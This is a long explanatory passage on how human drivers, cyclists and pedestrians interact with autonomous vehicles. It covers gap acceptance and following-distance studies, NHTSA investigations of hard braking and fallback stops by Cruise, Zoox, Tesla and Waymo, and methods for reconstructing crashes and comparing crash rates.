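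### Exploiting a vehicle that always yields

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) gives a theoretical reason to expect people to push in front of autonomous vehicles. It uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. When a pedestrian and a driver meet at a crosswalk without a signal, they are playing a game of chicken, in which each would like to go first but would rather give way than collide.

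The pedestrian's side of the argument can be put in a line of algebra. Let T be the value of the time saved by crossing now, r the chance that the vehicle won't stop, and D the harm of a collision. Crossing is worthwhile if

T > rD.

With a human driver, r may be small, but D is so large that the pedestrian often waits. An automated vehicle, as Millard-Ball explained in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, "will not be drunk or distracted", and it will follow the law. If the pedestrian believes it will always stop, r is zero and crossing is worthwhile however little time it saves. The vehicle cannot deter this, since everyone knows it will stop rather than hit someone.

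Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could cross with impunity, even in the middle of a block, and that automated vehicles would be slow in cities as a result. He thought this might also make cities friendlier to people on foot. His argument is based on a model that he had not tested on a street. It also depends on people recognising automated vehicles, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. Someone who can't tell which cars have a human driver may still wait. This objection is weaker for a vehicle like a Waymo, whose roof sensors make it easy to spot.

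A person who steps out or cuts in front of an automated vehicle saves a few seconds but may make it brake, which the driver behind may not expect. That driver takes on some of the risk and gets none of the benefit. Under Millard-Ball's argument, drivers also have no reason to follow an automated vehicle closely. If anything, they have a reason to leave more room, because it stops for everyone.

### Cutting in front

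Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (May 2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, tested whether drivers take smaller gaps in front of automated vehicles. They searched 25,906 recordings of about nine seconds each, taken by Waymo vehicles, for drivers who changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo itself and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles within 75 metres of it. Both groups come from the same recordings, so the traffic conditions are similar, though not identical.

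Drivers who cut in left a median gap of 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. The gap was below 10 metres in 68.0% of cut-ins ahead of Waymos and 51.8% of those ahead of human drivers. Drivers who cut in ahead of Waymos were also going faster, at a median of 51.7 km/h compared with 37.7 km/h. To check whether speed explained the shorter gaps, the researchers compared only cases in which the vehicle being cut off was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gaps were then 7.51 and 9.25 metres, which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers in 0.54 and 0.67 seconds.

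Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a vehicle that will give way. Others may have learned, perhaps without thinking about it, that a Waymo reliably slows down, in which case a shorter gap really is less risky.

Other results in the paper make the shorter gaps look less alarming. Gaps below 5 metres, the most dangerous, were rarer ahead of Waymos, at 9.1% of cut-ins compared with 14.4% ahead of human drivers. In 91.4% of cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was steady or growing. The median speed difference was 6.9 km/h, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins ahead of human drivers. This means the vehicles cutting in ahead of Waymos were typically pulling away faster, although the researchers call the difference a higher closing speed. A driver who is pulling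 away can reasonably accept a shorter gap. The speed check didn't account for this because it matched the speed of the vehicle being cut off, not the difference between the two vehicles' speeds.

How hard a Waymo brakes after a cut-in matters most to the driver behind it. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the median Waymo slowed by 2.42 km/h and the median human-driven vehicle by 1.42 km/h. The Waymo figure is a deceleration of about 0.34 metres per second squared, which few following drivers would notice. Any danger to them must come from rare cases of much harder braking, which a median doesn't show.

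### Following behind

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) compared how drivers behave in front of an automated vehicle with how they behave behind one. The researchers asked 18 men to drive their own cars along a quiet 3 km road in the Netherlands and interact with a Toyota Prius, which the same professional drove every time. On some runs, the Prius had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the professional held the bottom of the wheel so that his hands were harder to see. The Prius moved in nearly the same way on every run, so the participants were reacting to what they thought it was.

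Participants first watched the Prius approach and signalled by hand the last moment they would pull out in front of it. They chose smaller gaps when it looked automated. They then followed it for about a minute. Its appearance made no significant difference to their headway, as half of them kept a longer headway when it looked automated and half kept a shorter one. Finally, they overtook it. Participants who had read a reassuring description of its abilities pulled back in with an average headway of 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds on runs before anyone had read a description.

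Soni and colleagues propose that the pattern depends on who has to keep a safe distance. Drivers who pull out in front of a car leave that to the car, and they expect an automated one to do it well, but when they follow a car they have to keep the distance themselves. This fits Millard-Ball's argument, and it suggests that exploiting an automated vehicle's caution wouldn't by itself make drivers follow it more closely. Alhuraish and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of shorter following headways, but it didn't find them. This negative result is weak evidence, though, because the group was small and the positioning equipment was accurate only to about 4 metres, or roughly a quarter of a second at 60 km/h.

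Other researchers did find closer following. Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, ran experiments with Texas A&M University's automated Chevrolet Bolt. Their nine drivers kept shorter headways behind it than behind a human-driven car, and drove more smoothly. According to Rahmani and colleagues' summary, Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) also found shorter headways in Waymo's recordings, along with steadier driving and a longer time to collision.

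A driver can follow a steadily driven vehicle more closely and still have a longer time to collision. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, and the gap closes slowly when the vehicle ahead drives steadily. But the calculation assumes that both vehicles hold their speed. If the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, the driver behind has only the headway in which to react.

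### Why the gaps might be shorter

Trust is one explanation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested ten drivers in China for *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*. Some drivers, the "AV-believers", kept shorter headways behind an automated vehicle, sceptics kept longer ones, and the rest made no distinction. The difference disappeared when the drivers couldn't recognise the automated vehicle. The researchers concluded that drivers were responding to their opinion of the technology, not to how the vehicle drove.

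Smoother or slower driving could also lead people to follow an automated vehicle more closely, even if they don't trust it. In the simulator experiment by Sharma and colleagues, participants averaged 24.6 metres behind the automated-style car and 46.1 metres behind the human-style one. The researchers told participants only to stay behind the lead vehicle, and didn't tell them the purpose of the experiment. The automated-style car accelerated from each stop at only 0.5 metres per second squared, so participants may have caught up with it.

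In recordings of ordinary traffic, headways behind automated vehicles may look shorter even if drivers haven't changed their habits. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, used Lyft's data to test three possible reasons. Drivers might have been in different following situations when the recordings were made, the automated vehicles might have varied their driving less, and those vehicles might have driven differently in other ways. All three contributed.

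Headway also varies greatly by location. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (Leungbootnak, Li and colleagues, 2025) fitted a statistical model to five sets of recordings and estimated the most common headway at about 0.9 seconds on German motorways, 2.3 seconds in Waymo's data and 4.6 seconds in Lyft's. These figures cover traffic in general, not just people behind automated vehicles. A researcher who compared followers of automated vehicles in one dataset with followers of human drivers in another could therefore easily attribute to automation a difference caused by the road. Differences in speed can similarly distort comparisons of gaps measured in metres, because a headway of 1.5 seconds is 15 metres at 10 metres per second but 30 metres at 20.

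A change in the mix of vehicles can also look like a change in how people drive. In the truck simulator, the share of following time spent at gaps below one second fell from 13.9% to 7.7% as automated trucks became more common. Drivers were spending more time behind trucks, but they kept the same distances as before behind each type of vehicle, so the drop does not show that automation made them more careful.

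The explanations make different predictions, so researchers could tell them apart.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | Shorter gaps in front of a recognisable automated vehicle, with little change behind it |
| Trust | Shorter gaps behind it too, but only among people who recognise it and think well of it |
| Smoother driving | Shorter gaps behind it even when nobody can recognise it, and behind people who drive as smoothly |
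| Road, speed or mix of vehicles | No difference when the road, the speed and the types of vehicle are the same |

The best experiment would vary a vehicle's appearance and its driving style separately. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (2026) did this in a simulator, testing all four combinations of automated and human appearance and driving style. It found shorter headways behind automated vehicles, and smaller gaps when both vehicles had stopped. On real roads, a developer could have people drive some of its sensor-covered vehicles and compare the gaps other drivers leave behind them with the gaps they leave when the same vehicles drive themselves. If the gaps were equally short, the vehicle's driving style couldn't be the reason.

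Current evidence that people exploit automated vehicles' caution is stronger for people in front of the vehicles than for drivers behind them. Drivers probably follow automated vehicles more closely for several reasons, and how much each contributes is unknown. Developers need to know the reasons because painting over the logo might reduce other drivers' trust in the vehicle, but it wouldn't change gaps that are short because the vehicle drives smoothly.

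### Whether familiarity helps

People who live among automated vehicles will probably learn how they behave. A driver who has seen a Waymo stop for someone waiting at a crosswalk will be readier the next time, but may also become comfortable following more closely. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the following driver has to react within the headway to avoid a collision, so familiarity helps only if it shortens the driver's reaction time by more than it shortens the headway.

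Suppose a driver keeps a headway of 1.4 seconds but takes 1.5 seconds to react to an unexpected stop, and so is 0.1 seconds short. Experience might cut the reaction time to 1.25 seconds, leaving 0.15 seconds to spare. But if the headway also fell to 1.1 seconds, the driver would be 0.15 seconds short, which is worse than before.

The two effects also apply to different stops. Drivers can learn to expect a habit, such as a long wait at a stop sign, but not a false detection that happens once in thousands of miles. Following more closely reduces the margin in every stop. Familiarity should therefore reduce crashes at routine stops but could make them more likely at rare, hard stops. A vehicle that normally drives very smoothly may be at particular risk, because drivers behind it have a reason to follow closely and get no practice at reacting to sudden braking.

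There is little direct evidence either way. In the Dutch experiment, participants who followed the apparently automated car before overtaking it left less room when they pulled back in on later runs. But they encountered the car at most six times, and the gap that shrank was in front of it. In *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023), participants kept shorter headways as the share of automated vehicles rose, but they also held a steadier speed and reacted faster at traffic lights. Both effects can evidently occur together, although reacting quickly to a green light isn't the same as reacting quickly to a sudden stop.

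Learning also requires the vehicles to behave consistently. Rahmani and colleagues found differences between Waymo and Lyft vehicles, which lends some support to their worry that people who meet vehicles from several manufacturers will form conflicting expectations. A driver used to Waymos might misjudge a Zoox, and a software update could change how even a familiar vehicle behaves.

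## Judging whether the system contributed to a crash

To explain why a particular crash happened, investigators need the record of that crash, because general findings about how people drive around automated vehicles can't explain a single case. A robotaxi records its speed and braking, what its sensors detected and where its software predicted everyone nearby would go. Investigators can use these data to reconstruct the timeline, find out what the vehicle was braking for and whether the danger was real, and then replay the event with gentler braking or none.

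Investigators should consider fault only after judging whether the system contributed to the crash. If they start with fault, they may find that a motorcyclist was following too closely and close the case without asking why the automated vehicle braked.

### Reading the record

NHTSA's May 2024 letter to Zoox is a useful guide to the evidence needed. The agency asked for a timeline of each incident starting 30 seconds beforehand, along with video, the vehicle's speed when it began to brake and its peak deceleration. It also asked for the path the software had predicted for every road user who influenced the decision to brake, and a measure of the software's confidence in each prediction. Zoox also had to explain how it had searched its records for incidents, which matters because a search that is too narrow will miss some.

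The software's predictions help investigators judge whether the danger was real. A vehicle may brake for an object that doesn't exist, for a real person who was never likely to cross its path, or for someone who was about to. Hindsight can mislead investigators, because braking that proved unnecessary may still have been right. If cyclists in a certain position have a 1 in 10 chance of swerving, a vehicle may be right to slow for all of them, even though nine in ten won't swerve. It is fairer to check whether the events the software predicts happen about as often as it predicts. If it predicts that half the cyclists in some other position will swerve, and only one in a thousand does, it is badly overestimating the danger.

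A stop can be right even when nobody is in danger. In October 2025, a Waymo in San Mateo stopped at a junction with dead traffic lights, and a car hit it from behind. Waymo's account of the crash appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of one of the reports companies file under the Standing General Order. California drivers must treat dead traffic lights as stop signs, so the Waymo had a good reason to stop even if the junction was empty.

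### Replaying the crash

To decide whether the system contributed, investigators have to work out what would have happened if it had behaved differently. They can reuse everyone's recorded movements up to when the following driver began to react. After that, the recording is unreliable because the driver was reacting to braking that would have been different. Investigators then have to assume a reaction time and a braking rate for that driver, and they should try several values of each.

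Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi is travelling at 10 metres per second and a motorcyclist 12 metres behind it is travelling at 14. The robotaxi brakes at 5 metres per second squared for a cyclist alongside it. Once the motorcyclist reacts, the motorcycle slows at 6 metres per second squared.

| Robotaxi's braking | Rider reacts in 1.25 s | Rider reacts in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | Collision at a closing speed of 9.9 m/s | Collision at a closing speed of 11.5 m/s |
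| 2 m/s² | Rider misses by about 15 cm | Collision at a closing speed of 4.4 m/s |
| None | Rider has over 2.5 s to start braking or move over | Rider has over 2.5 s to start braking or move over |

Gentler braking prevents the crash if the rider reacts in 1.25 seconds, and cuts the closing speed by more than half if the rider takes 1.5 seconds. The hard braking therefore contributed in both cases, even though the rider was approaching fast with little room.

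The replay also has to cover the road ahead. At 10 metres per second, the robotaxi stops in 10 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared and in 25 metres if it brakes at 2. If the cyclist had really swerved into the lane 10 metres ahead, only the harder braking would have avoided a collision. Braking at 2 would not have been a sensible alternative, so the robotaxi would not have contributed to the crash behind it.

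NHTSA didn't ask Zoox to replay its crashes in this way, but it did ask for any simulations the company had run and for an explanation of how the braking in each incident had prevented collisions or made them less severe.

### Cruise and the person behind

Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, came under investigation for hard braking more than a year before Zoox did. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), a summary from the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, describes three crashes in which a Cruise vehicle braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind, and that road user then ran into it. All three vehicles had a safety driver on board. CBS News reported that one of the crashes, in March 2022, seriously injured a cyclist.

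Braking is an odd response to someone behind, because it brings the two closer together. It can make sense if the software expects that person to overtake and cut in, since slowing down opens up space in front. But if the person stays behind, or needs another second to get past, the vehicle slows down in the path of someone who was relying on it to keep moving, and the software's wrong prediction may cause a collision.

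Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three reasons for the unexpected braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could lose precision when that person was very near, or the vehicle could react by mistake to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the person behind. An investigator would need to know which of these happened in a given crash, because better predictions about motorcyclists would not keep a vehicle from braking for an obstacle that isn't there.

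NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured vulnerable road users. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". Many of the stops may have been necessary, and some probably prevented collisions. The chance that a needless stop will end in a crash could therefore be much higher than ten in 7,632.

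In August 2024, Cruise recalled the software on its entire US fleet of 1,194 vehicles at NHTSA's request, without accepting the agency's conclusion. NHTSA had found ten crashes, while Cruise identified eight between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to the braking. Cruise also told the agency that its vehicles braked unexpectedly at a rate "much lower than a human driver", but its recall report contains no figures and doesn't identify the data on human drivers it used.

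Cruise may well have been right about the rate, but the danger also depends on when a vehicle brakes. Suppose a human driver brakes unexpectedly ten times over some distance, once with someone close behind. A robotaxi brakes unexpectedly only twice over the same distance, but both times because someone is close behind. The robotaxi brakes unexpectedly a fifth as often as the human, but it brakes dangerously twice as often. Software that brakes in response to people behind it is especially likely to have this problem.

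Some press coverage made the investigation sound more favourable to Cruise than it was. A Reuters story published in Insurance Journal reported that none of the incidents NHTSA had analysed led to a crash or injuries. That finding covered only the other half of the investigation, on Cruise vehicles that had stopped in traffic and stayed there. The story reported the ten crashes further down.

### Two Zoox crashes in four days

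On 28 April 2024, four days after the Las Vegas crash, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic in San Francisco went around other vehicles, came up quickly behind a Zoox vehicle and crossed behind it from the left side of its lane to the right. The Zoox braked, and the motorcycle ran into its rear. Zoox wrote in its chronology that the software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". This crash is much closer to the Cruise pattern than the one in Las Vegas, where the Zoox had braked for a cyclist alongside and not for the motorcyclist.

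Both vehicles reacted to real people who were not in front of them. Zoox itself concluded that the vehicles had braked harder than necessary, so gentler braking was a sensible alternative. The chronology doesn't give the speeds and distances needed to determine whether it would have prevented the collisions. In Las Vegas it probably would have helped, because the motorcyclist was accelerating to overtake and needed only a little more time. The San Francisco crash is harder to judge, because a rider who crosses close behind a moving vehicle has very little room even if it slows gently.

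NHTSA found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three involved injuries. One was not reportable under the Standing General Order, so a researcher relying on the public crash reports would have missed it. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025.

Motorcyclists and cyclists are, unsurprisingly, prominent in both investigations. They can ride through gaps that a car can't use, cross from one side of a lane to the other in a second, and follow closely without being directly behind. Their paths are therefore harder to predict, and they have no crumple zone to protect them in a crash.

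Besides arguing that the injuries were minor and the situations rare, Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024 and that its driverless robotaxis had never had either of them. But Zoox had put temporary containment measures in place within a day of each crash. It kept them on its test vehicles until it updated their software at the end of July, and on its driverless vehicles until November. The lack of recurrences during those months suggests that the measures worked, but it is weak evidence of how often the original software would have braked in the same way.

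### Why NHTSA could leave fault aside

NHTSA sent Zoox thirteen numbered requests. Several were about causes and contributing factors, but none was about who was to blame. The agency did not need to know, because under US law a recall depends on whether a vehicle's design or performance creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The remedy is to repair the vehicles, not to compensate anyone. An airbag that fails to inflate is defective even if the driver it should have protected caused the crash.

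The same reasoning applies to people who follow too closely. They may be negligent, but every developer knows that they exist. If a gentler response from the software would prevent injuries when people make this common mistake, changing the software will make the road safer, whatever a court would decide about the rider. A recall also doesn't establish that the company was legally responsible for any earlier crash. A motorcyclist who sued Zoox would still face the presumption that the rear driver was at fault.

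NHTSA reached a different result with Tesla. It investigated 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars after owners complained of "phantom braking", meaning sudden braking with nothing in the way. These cars had driver-assistance systems and a human driver, not an automated driving system. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) reports about 25,900 incidents. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds before its driver pressed the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions and found that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause one. It closed the case in June 2026 without a recall but noted that it had not ruled out a defect.

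The Teslas usually reacted to dangers that didn't exist, but they were in no known crashes. A driverless vehicle has nobody to press the accelerator, so the same false alarm could last longer and end in a full stop. But a human on board isn't a reliable safeguard. The three crashes that prompted the Cruise investigation and the two that prompted the Zoox one all happened with a safety driver in the vehicle.

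NHTSA's best-known actions on Waymo in November 2026 concerned other behaviour. The agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles over school bus safety (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo also issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). The worry in such situations is usually that a vehicle will carry on when it should stop, and a developer could make that more likely by making its software generally less willing to brake.

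### Seventy-eight Waymo crashes

Cruise and Zoox were small operators when NHTSA investigated them. Waymo has the largest fleet, and the best collection of individual cases from it is Understanding AI's review of 78 crashes that Waymo reported between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
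| Someone ran into a moving Waymo in some other way | 12 |
| Nothing touched the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear responsibility | 4 |

In half of the 48 crashes from behind, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so replaying the crash doesn't help in judging whether the system contributed. A crash in Scottsdale in June 2026, after the review ended, is typical of the clearest cases. An SUV travelling at high speed veered across two lanes and hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Once it had stopped there, the Waymo could have avoided the crash only by running the light.

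Four of the other crashes from behind happened after a Waymo had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger, so where it stopped may have mattered. In another 13, the Waymo was moving. The timing and force of its braking are most likely to have made a difference in these crashes, but outsiders will find them difficult to judge because a short narrative may not include how hard the vehicle braked.

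In a report copied by Platform Aeronaut, Waymo described an October 2025 crash in San Francisco in which one of its vehicles braked for stopped traffic and then kept braking to prepare for a lane change. Someone following closely on an electric bike ran into the back of it and went to hospital with minor injuries. The vehicle had to brake for the traffic but may not have needed to brake for the lane change, so a useful replay would remove only the braking for the lane change. If the cyclist would have hit the vehicle anyway, that braking did not contribute to the crash.

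Understanding AI found two crashes in which a Waymo may have been hit from behind after phantom braking. In one, the Waymo stopped for a possible emergency vehicle. In the other, it began to move, stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no explanation. Of the 48 crashes, these are the strongest candidates for ones the system contributed to, because stopping for nothing adds risk from behind without any benefit. But an investigator would need the sensor data to confirm that nothing was there.

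A stop for a siren can be especially hard to assess, because whether it contributed to a crash could depend on where the emergency vehicle was. In another crash report in Platform Aeronaut's collection, the light had turned green and traffic was moving off when a Waymo detected a siren and stopped before the junction. The driver directly behind stopped too. A third driver then ran into that car and pushed it into the Waymo. The crash would very probably not have happened if the Waymo had driven on. Driving on was probably a sensible alternative if the siren was several streets away, but it was not if an ambulance was approaching.

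The four cases of mixed responsibility include one in Phoenix, where a Waymo braked and moved into the right-hand lane after a dog entered the road. Another vehicle then hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo had a reason to brake, but a vehicle might reasonably brake less hard for a dog than for a child if another vehicle is close behind.

Understanding AI concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of the 78 crashes, and that its vehicles' mistakes were "almost always mistakes of excessive caution". The possible exception was a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo hit a child near a school. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used video to reconstruct the crash. The girl got out of a car in a queue, crossed quickly in front of it and came out between two vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. Waymo says that it braked to 6 mph before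 hitting her, and that a human couldn't have braked as quickly, but a more cautious driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school.

This conclusion is plausible, but it is based mainly on Waymo's own accounts, which one journalist read without being able to replay the crashes. It also can't show that Waymo's caution does more harm than good, because there are no reports of any collisions that caution prevented. Even this much analysis is impossible for some other companies, such as Tesla, which redacts the narratives in its reports, so outsiders can't reconstruct the timeline.

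Zoox's reports are more informative. In one post-recall crash from the same period, a Zoox was in a left-turn lane when a car in the opposite turn lane "accelerated abruptly". The Zoox braked, a vehicle hit it from behind, and the Zoox's test driver reported an injury. The braking was justified if the oncoming car was about to turn across the Zoox's path, but if that car had only rolled forward, the Zoox overreacted in the same way that led to the recall.

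### A death in Tempe

One of the 48 crashes from behind killed a motorcyclist. At 1:21 am on 14 September 2025, an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right into a car park. In the report copied by Platform Aeronaut, Waymo wrote that the car's turn signal was on and that it was yielding to a pedestrian crossing the entrance. The motorcyclist ran into its rear left corner and fell into the next lane, where a passing car hit the rider and drove away. Police later found that car's driver, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*.

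The pedestrian was a good reason to slow down, and the turn signal gave people behind some warning. The Waymo was doing 8 mph at impact, but the report doesn't give its earlier speed or how hard it had braked. If it braked late and sharply, a smoother approach might have saved the rider while still protecting the pedestrian. But nothing in the report suggests late braking, and if the Waymo slowed gradually, as a human driver would for the same turn, it is hard to see what it should have done differently. It probably contributed little or nothing to the crash.

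The crash does weaken one of Zoox's arguments. Zoox pointed to the low severity of injuries in its own collisions, but a motorcyclist who falls in traffic may suffer minor injuries or die depending on whether another car is coming. Four collisions are too few to show how severe the next one is likely to be.

### When a vehicle stops and stays there

Hard braking gives a following driver a second or two to react, but a fallback stop may leave the vehicle in the road for minutes or hours. In the summary that opened its Cruise case, NHTSA warned that other drivers might swerve into oncoming traffic or bike lanes to avoid a stranded vehicle, and that the vehicle might delay emergency services. When the agency closed the case, it had found no crashes or injuries among the stoppages it reviewed. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the vehicle stopped and whether its hazard lights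 made it easy to see.

The freeway stop near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 shows how dangerous a stopping place can be. According to the copy of Waymo's report held by Platform Aeronaut, it was raining and the Waymo was carrying a passenger. The car stopped at the stop sign at the end of the ramp, then pulled onto the freeway and stopped again. The SUV that later steered around the Waymo hit the side of the pickup with its front left corner.

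The SUV's driver was probably at fault for moving into an occupied lane, especially as four other drivers had got past safely. Their getting past is irrelevant to whether the Waymo contributed. If the right-hand lane had been clear, the SUV could have picked up speed in it and waited for a gap. The Waymo might also have been able to drive to the next exit from the start, since it continued along the freeway in autonomous mode after the crash, once its passenger had got out.

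It is unclear whether the vehicle was allowed on the freeway. Understanding AI described it as not qualified for freeways, but Waymo answered "yes" on the report form to whether it was within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which a system is designed. Waymo may have used a broader definition on the form. An investigator would want to resolve this, because a vehicle that was allowed on the freeway had much less reason to stop there.

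Each driver who has to go around a stopped vehicle faces a small risk, so the total risk grows with the length of the stop. On US 101, five vehicles reached the Waymo in 138 seconds, or about one every 28 seconds. At that rate, nearly 100 drivers would have to go around a vehicle stopped for 45 minutes. According to a passenger's Reddit post, a Waymo in Miami stopped for that long in March 2026 after reaching the edge of its service area. The passenger wrote that it braked abruptly and blocked a highway ramp diagonally until a tow truck came. Several cars had to swerve around it, although nobody crashed.

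Other stoppages can attract little attention and involve no collision with the stopped vehicle. In October 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in its lane with its left signal on, waiting to move into a turn lane, and a car and an SUV stopped behind it. According to the report in Platform Aeronaut's collection, someone alleged that the Waymo contributed to a collision between two SUVs. A human driver who missed the turn lane might have done the same, or might have driven on and turned at the next junction.

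### Many vehicles stopping at once

A fallback stop usually responds to a problem with one vehicle, but the same problem can affect a whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some halted in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

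A larger stoppage affected Baidu's Apollo Go in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Between 80 and 100 driverless cars stopped on ring roads and other main roads, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days later. Several drivers couldn't avoid the stationary cars and ran into them from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The commentary attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to the company's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that made each car stop where it was.

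Police said nobody was hurt and a system fault was the likely cause. Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August but had still not published the exact cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). China had resumed issuing robotaxi permits in July after suspending them for several months, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

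If the commentary is right about the cause, the cars contributed to the crashes behind them. Their sensors and steering presumably still worked, so they could have pulled over or left the main road without help from the cloud. A draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, would require automated vehicles to handle a lost connection sensibly by themselves. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable for one car on a quiet street, but when a hundred cars stop on fast roads at night, far more drivers meet a hazard, and police and company staff can't reach all the cars quickly.

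Staying still can also hurt someone directly. In Scottsdale in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph. It then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. In 2023, a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco made the opposite mistake. After another vehicle threw a woman into its path, the Cruise stopped with her underneath it, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made their software more reluctant to move after a crash because of that case, which would have been right for most crashes but not for the one in Scottsdale.

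### Injuries inside the vehicle

Hard braking can hurt people even when nobody is behind. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) summarises a review by the news site TechCrunch of test-driver injuries that companies reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after a vehicle braked for no apparent reason. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt stops, sometimes for debris that wasn't there.

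A needless stop on an empty road never becomes a crash report, but it may still sprain the neck of someone on board. Records of these injuries therefore reveal some of the false alarms that would have been dangerous with a motorcyclist close behind. The injuries themselves are not an interaction externality, because no other road user had to react.

The system's contribution is also easier to judge when no one else is involved. If a vehicle brakes hard for no reason and its occupant gets whiplash, gentler braking would almost certainly have prevented the injury. Waymo said safety was its priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with people on board during development. Zoox said hard braking was sometimes necessary and the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test vehicles had covered.

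## Measuring how often automated vehicles are struck from behind

Studying single crashes can show that a vehicle's braking contributed to an injury, but not whether such injuries are common. Of the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 48 were hits from behind. Whether that is a lot depends on how often drivers would have hit ordinary cars from behind over the same distance on the same streets.

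### From crash reports to a rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, but researchers have to make choices that can change the result severalfold.

Researchers first choose which crashes to count. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, calculated that automated vehicles drove about 42,000 miles between accidents, while conventional cars drove about 500,000. But California made companies report any damage, while the figure for conventional cars came from crashes serious enough for a police report, so a scuffed bumper counted for an automated vehicle but usually not for a conventional car. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, pointed out this mismatch.

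Researchers can get round this by finding human data that include minor bumps, by counting only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, or by reading each company report and judging whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Towing is a poor test of severity, because companies often tow a vehicle that can no longer drive itself, even if a person could have driven it home. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 after which the other party's vehicle was towed.

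The roads have to match too, because other drivers have more chances to hit a car in dense traffic. The units also have to match. According to Waymo, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's own rate counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

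The human crash rate also needs correcting because people don't report every crash. If police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, as NHTSA estimates, researchers should divide the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. A fleet that seemed as safe as human drivers before this correction would have a rate ratio of 0.68 after it.

Researchers also have to split the total by crash type to learn about following drivers. This leaves few crashes in each group, so each rate needs an interval showing how much chance could have affected it. The intervals below are 95% intervals, which means that if a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

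### Early testing in California

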